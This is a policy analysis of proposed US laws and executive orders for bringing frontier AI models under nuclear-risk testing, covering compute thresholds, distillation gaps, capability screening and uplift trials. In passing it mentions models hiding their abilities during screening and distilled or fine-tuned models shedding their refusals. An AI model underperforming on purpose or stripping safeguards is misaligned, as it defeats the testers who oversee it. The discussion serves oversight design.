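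*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's spending alone would exceed the ATOMIC Act's five-year spending threshold several times over. If meeting that threshold is enough by itself, the Act covers Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable models in the world. If the compute test applies as well, the Act may cover only a few of Anthropic's models. Congress should make the spending test sufficient by itself or lower the compute threshold.

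Anthropic favours a lower threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that Anthropic saw 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and that this threshold could miss some strong models. He expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that mainly burdened rivals, although his expectation depends on Anthropic's belief that it trains more efficiently than they do.

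McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. If he is right, the threshold failed to cover a model that Rep. Lori Trahan called OpenAI's "most powerful model to date" in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). But McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so his remark about OpenAI's model is weaker evidence than the disclosure about Claude.

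Such capable models can fall below the threshold partly because of training done after the original run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text at the end of that run, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan uses these cases to show how much reinforcement learning can add. The comparisons are rough because the companies measure prediction on different text and the index combines tests run in different ways.

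### How quickly the threshold ages

Even a well-chosen threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with each operation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image recognition system fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. The rate appears to be much higher for language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year.

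Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models share methods and data but differ in compute, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

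The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold (earlier estimate for language models) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
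| 20-fold (their estimate from Llama 3.1 alone) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months, so cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would restore its original reach for only that long. At the threefold rate, the cut would last about two years. Either way, Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold, because under the FRONTIER Act officials could only raise it.

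The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the estimates range from no improvement to a factor of 50, mostly because k is hard to pin down. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. His hypothetical example is a method that gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. Gains might therefore slow down as a capability moves to smaller runs, which makes the later columns of the table less reliable than the earlier ones. Such a slowdown would probably not help regulators much, since even 2.8 × 10^24 operations is a large run by the standards of Davidson's example.

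Ho and colleagues measure general capability with benchmarks that lean towards mathematics and reasoning, but help with a nuclear weapon also depends on specialized facts. Smaller models can store fewer of these facts, so the cost of training a model that can provide this help may fall more slowly, except where a search tool supplies the facts. Nobody has published a similar trend for nuclear tasks, and some of the benchmark results needed to calculate one would be secret.

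Rules based on the cost of a single model would become outdated even faster than rules based on a count of operations, because computing also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this means a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched a year later for about $13 million, far below the AI Kill Switch Act's figure. Tests based on a company's total spending hold up better for the leading developers, whose budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Josh You. But these tests would not cover a newcomer that reproduces last year's best model on a small budget.

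### Systems that a compute threshold leaves out

Distilled models are probably the most important of the systems that would stay below the threshold even if efficiency stopped improving. A developer makes one by training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations, less than one 250th of the threshold, but the student benefits from all the compute that went into the teacher. The FRONTIER Act would add that earlier compute if the developer had modified the teacher itself, but this would not seem to apply to a student trained from scratch, which is a new model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for a related reason, which is that the compute used in a student's own training run may be a poor measure of its capability.

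Modified open-weight models are another gap. Someone who downloads a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses another 10^24 to train it on nuclear engineering has a model at 5.1 × 10^25, about half the threshold, even though the extra training may have added the relevant nuclear knowledge and removed the model's refusals. S. 2938 covers more cases when the original model is above 10^26, because it treats anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use as its developer. A company of five people could then have to give the government a full evaluation. The ATOMIC Act's spending test would exempt that company, as would the FRONTIER Act's spending tests for large developers.

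Specialized scientific models are also usually small. The 2023 order accounted for this in biology by setting a lower threshold, but none of the current bills does the same for nuclear science, and the FRONTIER Act covers only models with broad training data and general uses. A nuclear threshold would be harder to write because the physics and engineering relevant to weapons overlap with ordinary research in energy, medicine and materials, whereas biological sequences are a distinct kind of data that a regulator can recognize. A low threshold for every model trained mainly on physics would cover many harmless university projects.

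A threshold on training also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, including when many copies work together. S. 2938's definition of "computing power" mentions the resources used to run models, but its threshold applies only to what the developer used to train the system, so the resources a user devotes to running a model would not bring it into the programme.

### Whether testing large developers also tests small ones

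When Deseret News asked whether lesser-known companies might be the greater danger, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio predicted that testing the largest developers would in effect test the smaller ones too, because many smaller models are trained on the answers of larger ones. He gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which he said put millions of questions to American models and trained its own model on the answers.

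If testers find that a teacher model cannot help with some step towards a weapon, even with its safeguards removed, a student model trained only on its answers probably can't either. Evaluating a few leading models could then give early warning about many others, which would be a sensible use of scarce experts.

The argument works only if the government has tested the teacher and the student has no other important source of ability. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many good teachers would fall below the ATOMIC Act's compute threshold. A developer can also combine answers from several teachers, add technical papers, and then use reinforcement learning to improve on all of the teachers. A distilled model calculates its answers in the same way as any other language model, and its owner can train it further or connect it to a search engine, contrary to Caprio's description of DeepSeek's model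 as one that "doesn't actually process" and can't take in anything new.

The argument is weakest on safeguards, because a good result for a teacher model's safeguards is no evidence about its student. Suppose a teacher model has the knowledge to help with a weapon but refuses almost every such request, and its developer bans the few users who persist. Testers might reasonably conclude that the public version adds little risk. But a student model trained on a million of the teacher's ordinary physics answers could pick up much of that knowledge without the refusals, and the teacher's developer could not ban the student's users.

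The national laboratories could easily check Caprio's prediction by giving the same test to a large model and several smaller models known to be distilled from it, then measuring how much of the larger model's nuclear capability carried over. Developers who distil a rival's model without permission have reason to hide it, so the laboratories might have to start with models whose developers openly name the model they distilled. The ATOMIC Act would need to let NNSA test at least a sample of models from developers far below the $2 billion threshold.

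## Coverage by demonstrated or suspected capability

To cover distilled models and other capable systems that take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, lawmakers need a capability trigger, a rule that applies to a system because of what it can do. The trigger may be a test score, an official's finding or a standard that an agency sets by regulation. It may also rest on suspicion, such as when a developer has reported a warning sign, the model belongs to a sensitive scientific field, or someone has installed it in a nuclear facility. The federal government already uses one capability trigger, which covers hacking.

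### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order, which contains no compute threshold, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

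A designation has few formal consequences. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive it before the public. The order rules out mandatory licensing. A developer that disagrees with a designation can decline to take part, but it has no appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

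The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had still not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Most of the available detail comes from people briefed by officials. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with restricted staff access and detailed logs. Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible.

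Testers given a nearly finished model would partly be measuring its tendency to refuse, because such a model usually has its safeguards in place. Anthropic met this problem in its own chemical and biological tests. It would be better if testers also received a version without refusal training. A developer that learns of a serious problem in the fourth week also has only a few days to fix it before the planned release.

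### Whether the order reaches nuclear capability

The order does not cover models on the basis of nuclear capability. Its text never mentions the word "nuclear" or the Department of Energy, and cyber capability is the only kind it directs the agencies to benchmark. A model that could give a hostile government excellent advice on weapons physics but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a presidential memorandum issued three days later gives the Secretary of Energy a role in making data centres and advanced AI more secure. That work could include joint testing with companies, but it does not change which models the order covers.

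It is less clear whether the August framework covers nuclear risks. The phrase "national security risks" would ordinarily include them, and officials could read it that way. But the framework carries out an order about cyber capability, and The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes the framework's tests as cybersecurity assessments. The framework most likely does not test for nuclear knowledge, though only its publication would settle this.

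The Commerce Department's voluntary tests do not clearly cover nuclear capabilities either. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that they focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NNSA's tests of Anthropic's models are the main known federal tests of nuclear capabilities.

The cyber benchmark is still relevant to attacks on power plants and command systems, but the NSA is not expert in weapons design. To extend the order to the other risks, the president could add a second classified benchmark, written by NNSA, and let the Secretary of Energy use it to designate models.

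Open-weight models are outside the framework. According to Axios, the text explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the Daily Signal, reports that officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The exclusion is easier to defend as a limit on regulation than as a limit on testing. Anyone can download a published model, so government testers need no agreement with its developer. But nobody can recall the weights after release, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

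### Who sets the standard and who applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. This is the natural reading of the order, although "such a determination" could refer to only one of these decisions. Liu worries that nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch mistakes.

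Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These non-government institutions work mainly for federal sponsors, already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but expects the burden to be manageable.

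The criticism seems right, although an outside assessor would correct some errors more easily than others. A second team can discover that officials misread a model's results by running the benchmark again. But if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, rerunning it will produce the same misleading score, so the team also needs the authority to criticize the questions. A developer could not do this because it cannot see the questions.

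The national laboratories are the obvious outside assessors for a nuclear version of the proposal. But NNSA oversees the ones that know most about weapons, so those laboratories would be checking their own sponsor's standard. Having Los Alamos write the test and Lawrence Livermore grade it, or the reverse, could partly solve this. The two laboratories already review each other's work on warheads.

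### Powers to adjust coverage

Any coverage rule will need changing as models improve, and the main bills give very different powers to change it. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced AI system to replace the figure of 10^26. The new definition could use a lower or higher figure, or be based on capability. It takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law, which requires passage by both chambers and normally the president's signature. An ordinary amendment requires the same steps, and the bill provides no faster procedure, so the Secretary could do little more than suggest a change.

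The FRONTIER Act lets an under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Yet the under secretary must aim for thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. If a review found several dangerous models trained with about 3 × 10^25 operations, the under secretary could decline to raise the threshold but could not lower it to cover them.

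This design protects only against covering too much, which is a reasonable concern. As computing gets cheaper, many ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations, and officials will need to release them from pointless duties. Small companies can also plan ahead more easily if an agency cannot suddenly decide to regulate them. But the evidence about efficiency suggests that covering too little is at least as likely.

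The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would leave far more to officials. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue regulations with "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and to designate the covered models and developers. The Secretary would have to consult outside experts and give particular weight to a list of dangerous capabilities, including nuclear ones. The phrase "other thresholds" would still allow a cautious Secretary to reuse the threshold of 10^26 operations.

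A compromise would let officials lower a threshold or add a capability by regulation, effective after perhaps 180 days. Congress can already overturn agency rules by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act. If Congress did not act, the updated rule would stay in force, whereas under S. 2938 the old one would.

### A duty to report warning signs

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act as H.R. 9477. Its main provision would require developers of designated models to tell the Commerce Department about certain events and discoveries within seven days. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists Sara Jacobs, who also co-sponsors the ATOMIC Act, among the bill's supporters and shows no votes so far.

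A developer would have to report, for example, a capability that could give material uplift to people who otherwise could not develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon, even if nobody has misused the model. The bill excludes deceptive behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, but it does not exclude weapons capabilities found that way. A company whose own red team found serious nuclear uplift would therefore have to report it.

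The duty also covers near misses, where only luck prevented a likely and serious harm. If a user obtained dangerous help but lacked the skill or intent to use it, the developer could not count this as a success for its safeguards. Near misses are useful evidence because they should be much more common than disasters.

The duty is weaker for nuclear risks than for cyber ones because it applies only when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. A company can usually tell whether its model has broken into a test network, but without classified information it often cannot tell whether an answer about weapons is correct. The bill also does not generally require companies to look for reportable events, so a company that doesn't test its models for nuclear capabilities would have less to report than a competitor that does. Commerce could reduce this problem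 by asking companies to report signs they can recognize without a clearance, such as a sudden improvement on open tests of nuclear engineering.

The bill is meant to reduce the risks of reporting honestly. Reports would be exempt from public disclosure, and governments could not use them to regulate or sue the developer, except to respond to a risk or enforce the reporting law itself. These protections seem sensible, since the government mainly wants the information. Failure to comply could bring a penalty of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues.

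A larger gap is that only designated developers must report. A small company that finds its model unexpectedly good at weapons questions has no duty to tell anyone until Commerce designates the model, and Commerce has no reason to designate a model that looks unremarkable. Similarly, the provision on modified models covers someone who "substantially modifies a covered model" so that it meets a threshold, but not someone who trains an uncovered model on nuclear engineering. Commerce would have to designate the resulting model separately. A simple correction would be to require all developers to report nuclear uplift, while limiting the other duties to designated developers.

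### Scientific field and place of use

A lower compute threshold for one field, like the one for biology in the 2023 executive order, covers models because their subject raises suspicion, not because officials know that any particular model is dangerous. It keeps most of the practical advantages of counting operations, since a developer still knows before training whether the rule applies.

The amount of nuclear knowledge in a model may have little to do with whether a rule for models trained "mainly" on nuclear science covers it. Suppose a general model trains on 15 trillion tokens of text, of which 2 per cent, or 300 billion tokens, concern nuclear science. A specialist model that trains on 100 billion tokens, all about nuclear science, has a third as much relevant material. The rule could cover the specialist model but never the general one. A developer near the line could also avoid the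 rule by adding unrelated text to the training data.

A rule based on place of use would cover any AI system that could affect safety, security or command decisions at a nuclear installation, regardless of its size or abilities. Ortega's proposed incident regime, which starts from critical sectors, comes closest to this approach, but none of the bills discussed here uses place of use as a coverage rule. Nobody would have to test a system to know whether the rule applies, because the operator knows what it has installed. The wording would need to exclude systems such as a chatbot that drafts the staff newsletter, and it might miss a model that an engineer consults informally on a phone. The rule would also not address members of the public asking commercial models for help with a weapon.

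### Circularity and the two-stage reply

If a capability trigger allows officials to test only dangerous models, they must know the result before they can begin. A compute threshold avoids this problem, but Executive Order 14409 has a version of it. Developers can ask the government whether a model meets the designation, and can then give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. But the designation depends on a benchmark, and running a benchmark requires some access to the model. The order does not specify how much access the first step involves.

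The usual reply is to require only suspicion at first, then use a simple screen followed by a full test to establish whether the system has the capability. LawAI, a law and AI research group, took roughly this position in comments on a draft California policy report. It called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement. It also suggested judging a coverage definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, and how clear and flexible it is.

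If a model must exceed 10^26 operations before its capabilities are screened, the second stage can only remove models from the programme, and every distilled model remains outside it. To widen coverage, the first stage has to admit models for any one of several reasons. For instance, a model might go to screening if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, distilled it from a covered model, or recorded a high score for it on an open test of nuclear science. The screen could consist of unclassified questions and take a day or two.

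This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much work screening could save. Suppose 200 models a year are screened and four of them are dangerous. If the screen flags 95 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, about 23 models (3.8 + 19.6) need full testing. At 12 person-weeks per test, full testing would take about 280 person-weeks a year, compared with 2,400 if all 200 models were fully tested. The screen would miss about one dangerous model every five years.

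That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the screen flags 95 per cent of dangerous models. If models hide their abilities, or testers put little effort into elicitation, the screen might flag only 70 per cent and miss more than one dangerous model a year. Random checks would not help much, because fully testing ten of the roughly 178 models that passed would have about a 7 per cent chance each year of finding one that the screen had missed. It would be more useful to retest models that only just passed, and those that did unexpectedly badly on nuclear questions given their general ability in physics.

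A more basic objection is that there is no agreed version of the full test yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, argues that nuclear capability is one of several capabilities in the framework that lack agreed evaluation methods. The framework left the Commerce Department's testing centre to develop them later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. The lack of agreed methods is a serious problem for a law that attaches penalties to a score, but less serious for a screen, which does not have to measure risk accurately as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model. Congress could therefore begin with screening and evidence-gathering, and wait to set binding capability thresholds until the methods are better.

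### Notice, burden and discretion

Coverage based on capability gives developers poor notice, because they cannot predict a model's score on a secret benchmark the way they can calculate its training compute in advance. The August framework made this worse than necessary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that officials did not let companies scan or photograph the final document, so attendees had to rely largely on memory. One source summarized the definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models the framework included.

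Smaller developers are hurt most by this. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), about 28 organizations asked the president to publish the framework, partly because sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it for national security.

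That distinction should work for nuclear tests too. NNSA has a better reason than most agencies to keep its test questions secret, because they could reveal classified information. It has much less reason to hide who decides, how long a decision takes or what a developer must submit. A developer could describe its model and receive a private answer, by a fixed date, on whether the model is covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is meant to provide a structure for such enquiries.

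In the screening example, about 20 of the 23 flagged models are harmless. Many of these would probably belong to people working on reactors, fusion or cancer treatment, because their models are supposed to be good at nuclear physics. A university group might wait weeks for a result and, if it was unfavourable, might not have the clearances to learn why. The government can keep the burden on researchers small by paying for the tests, setting a deadline, and letting them keep using a flagged model privately in the meantime. Some burden would remain, which is a good reason to start from signs that a model can help with weapons instead of general competence in nuclear physics.

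An official who can designate models on secret grounds can also favour friends and punish critics. The strongest evidence that this is a practical concern is a case outside the framework. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations.

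This account comes from the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), released by Senator Schiff's office. In it, five senators acknowledged that the security concern may have been real. The department did not disclose the concern at the time, and later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. The senators asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fixable vulnerability and a capability that is unacceptable in itself. They also asked what notice a company receives, whether it can submit technical evidence, and how it can seek reconsideration. It would be good to require a nuclear programme to answer the same questions, because a single successful prompt is not enough to show that a model provides significant uplift.

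In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that such actions make the framework voluntary in name only. He notes that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after Anthropic's suspension. One abuse he imagines is giving one party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other's. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

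An advantage of the ATOMIC Act is that its programme has no power to block a release, which gives officials little to abuse. But June's events suggest that this protection is incomplete, since another department could act on the programme's findings under some other law. A right to challenge any restriction in court would therefore still be valuable, and the judge could examine classified evidence in private.

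### Five systems compared

It is easier to see what the rules do by applying them to the same invented systems:

- The **large model** took 2 × 10^26 operations. Its developer has $1 billion in recent revenue and has spent $5 billion on AI.
- The **efficient model** is about equally capable but took only 6 × 10^25. It belongs to a different company with similar finances, which has no model above the threshold.
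- The **distilled model** took 3.6 × 10^23, and a start-up has published its weights.
- The **physics model** belongs to a university group and simulates radiation shielding. It has 10 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens, mostly simulation data, which comes to 1.8 × 10^23 operations.
- The **plant agent** is a small general model, trained with 10^24 operations, that a vendor has adapted to advise operators in a commercial reactor's control room.

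The last three rows of the table are hypothetical rules. "Covered" means that the rule applies, not that anyone would test the system for nuclear risks.

| Rule | Large model | Efficient model | Distilled model | Physics model | Plant agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act, and the ATOMIC Act if both its tests apply | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
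| ATOMIC Act if spending alone is enough | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Covered if its cyber capability is high enough; voluntary | Same as the large model | Excluded as open-weight | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably | Probably, if Commerce uses capability | Only if Commerce designates it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
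| 10^23 threshold for models trained mainly on nuclear science | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Place of use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Two-stage screen with several ways in | Full test | Full test | Full test if flagged | Screened, probably cleared | Possibly screened, for the wrong risk |

The three bills in the first row have the same coverage here, though they differ in many other ways. Executive Order 14409 handles the efficient model better because it doesn't depend on compute, but the model would be examined only for its ability to hack. The order currently adds nuclear coverage in the first two columns only where the harm would come through hacking.

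The distilled model is the most worrying omission. Users can remove its safeguards, its developer cannot withdraw it, and neither the compute rules nor the order would lead anyone to test it. The two-stage screen would catch it at modest cost. The special threshold for nuclear science would miss the distilled model and catch the physics model, which is harmless in this example and could have cost as little as $250,000 to train at the chip prices assumed earlier.

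Only the rule based on place of use reliably covers the plant agent. A screen for weapons knowledge would probably clear it, correctly, but would not show whether it gives good advice during an equipment failure. The compute rules are also rather arbitrary here, because they could cover one agent but not another that does the same job, depending on which model the vendor started from. If the vendor had built the agent by substantially modifying the large model, S. 2938 would cover the vendor as a developer.

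## Measuring whether a model could help someone obtain a nuclear weapon

Once a model enters a federal programme, testers have to find out how much it could help someone obtain a nuclear weapon. There is still no agreed test for this, but developers have worked out most of a method for biological weapons, and its main steps also apply to nuclear weapons. Testers choose an actor, list the stages the actor must complete, pick those where advice could matter, test the model on them, and compare the result with what the actor could do without the model.

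### The actor and the stages

The choice of actor affects every later step. For Claude Opus 4, in 2025, Anthropic considered both an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a state programme with moderate resources. A model might help the state programme by designing a new weapon or lowering technical barriers. A clear introduction to the subject would help a science graduate but not the state's laboratory, which might save months with advice the graduate couldn't follow. A finding of "little uplift" is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers specify which actor they considered.

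Someone trying to obtain a nuclear weapon generally has to organize and pay for the effort, acquire material, design a device, build it, and move or use it. OpenAI's voluntary safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds secrecy as a condition. It describes a nuclear capability that speeds up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected".

A model could help a group keep its plans secret by reducing the number of specialists it needs, and a test of the model's knowledge would not show this benefit. Suppose a group needs five specialists, and each has a 10 per cent chance of going to the police. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. If a model lets the group manage with two specialists, the chance rises to 81 per cent, even if the model knows no more than the three people it replaced.

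Testers should spend most of their time on bottlenecks, the stages an actor is least likely to complete. If an actor has a 90 per cent chance of completing a stage, advice that raises it to 99 per cent multiplies the overall chance of success by only 1.1. Advice that raises the chance of completing another stage from 10 to 40 per cent multiplies it by four. But finding the bottlenecks takes people who know why real attempts fail, and even in biology such experts disagree. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally thought hands-on know-how was important, but some thought others overstated it as a barrier. In the nuclear field, many of the most knowledgeable people cannot discuss the subject.

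The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, tried to work around this in 2025 by holding workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities instead of weapon design. According to the forum's *Research Update* (2026), experts in AI and nuclear security at the workshops identified three ways AI could in theory help: combining public information to find a facility's weaknesses, planning an attack, and deceiving or manipulating staff.

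The Forum suggests that this choice of subject avoids the need for highly classified information. That seems only partly true, because the Forum also reports that much of the critical information about security procedures and vulnerabilities is sensitive or classified. To get around this, testers could invent a facility, write a realistic public record for it, and build in weaknesses that only they know. They could then see whether people with the model find more of these weaknesses than people without it.

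### What each kind of test can prove

Anthropic divides its tests by the conclusion they support. If a model does badly on a "rule-out" test, the company can be confident that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model does well on a "rule-in" test, which is harder and usually involves human participants, the company concludes that the model has the capability. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which are much easier to run.

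**Knowledge questions** are the cheapest test to run. OpenAI gave its deep research model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, and a set of difficult questions on expert and tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up through practice. The second set was unclassified but potentially sensitive. A low score on such a set is fairly good evidence that a model would be a poor adviser, provided that it answered as well as it could and had the tools a real user would have.

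A high score proves much less. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a score of 60 per cent on a virology test on which human experts average 22 per cent. xAI points out that such scores show a greater capability to enable weapons development but not necessarily a greater risk. Anthropic's models had also passed the expert average by then, yet specialists who questioned Claude Opus 4 at length still found errors that would have stopped many attackers. Once every new model beats the experts, testers can't learn much about any of them from the test.

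The margins of error on these scores can also be too narrow, as OpenAI warns, because it calculates them by resampling the model's repeated attempts at the same questions. For example, a model that gives the same answers every time and gets 80 per cent of 222 questions right would have a margin of zero, but its score could have moved by about five points if the testers had drawn a different 222 questions from the same subject.

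In **expert red teaming**, specialists hold long conversations with the model and judge how much it could help an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts gave the model a 3, meaning it was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0, so the average of 2 matches none of their ratings.

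This disagreement suggests that the result depends on how each expert approaches the model, not only on the model itself. If an expert fails to get a dangerous answer, that doesn't prove the model can't give one. Experts may also supply some of the skill themselves. Anthropic's reviewers found that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. An expert might therefore get a much better plan from the model than a novice would, and overestimate the danger from novices.

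**Long agent tasks** test whether a model can complete a whole process using tools, without human help. On two such tasks in virology, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These tests are more like real work than isolated questions are, but they are hard to grade. Anthropic plans to retire a related test on evading DNA screening, partly because its automatic grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. An automatic grader for nuclear tasks would have the same problem, and the correct answers might be classified.

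Only controlled uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps, because they compare people who have access to the model with similar people who don't. They are also the slowest and most expensive tests, and the developers discussed here have not published one for nuclear weapons.

### Uplift and its statistics

The simplest measure of uplift, U, is a difference between two success rates:

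U = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ is the share who succeed without it. Testers should assign people to the groups at random. Otherwise one group might have more capable people, and the difference between p₁ and p₀ would partly reflect their ability.

Suppose a laboratory recruits 40 engineers, gives 20 of them the model, and sets everyone the same task. Eight succeed with the model and four without it, so the uplift is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this result would vary if the laboratory repeated the trial with different people, is:

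√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.14

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −8 to +48 points, so the result is consistent with the model slightly hindering people or more than tripling their success rate. If the true uplift were 20 points, a trial of this size would have about a 30 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 80 people in each group.

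On a task this hard, it is quite likely that nobody will succeed. If all 20 people with the model fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, which would be alarming if thousands of people had access to the model. Testers therefore tend to give marks for partial progress.

Anthropic compared people working with and without a model in a biological weapons trial for its 2025 models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, give or take 13 points. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, give or take 13. Access to the model therefore raised the average score by 38 points, but it did not increase the number of plans free of critical errors, because every participant made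 at least one.

Anthropic based its limits mainly on the ratio of the scores, which was about 2.5. It considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. But with the control group at 25 per cent, no result could have reached the upper limit, because even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. The lower limit was more useful, but the groups were too small to apply it with confidence. If the 13-point margins are 95 per cent margins, the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4. Anthropic was right to treat the result as too close to rule out the danger.

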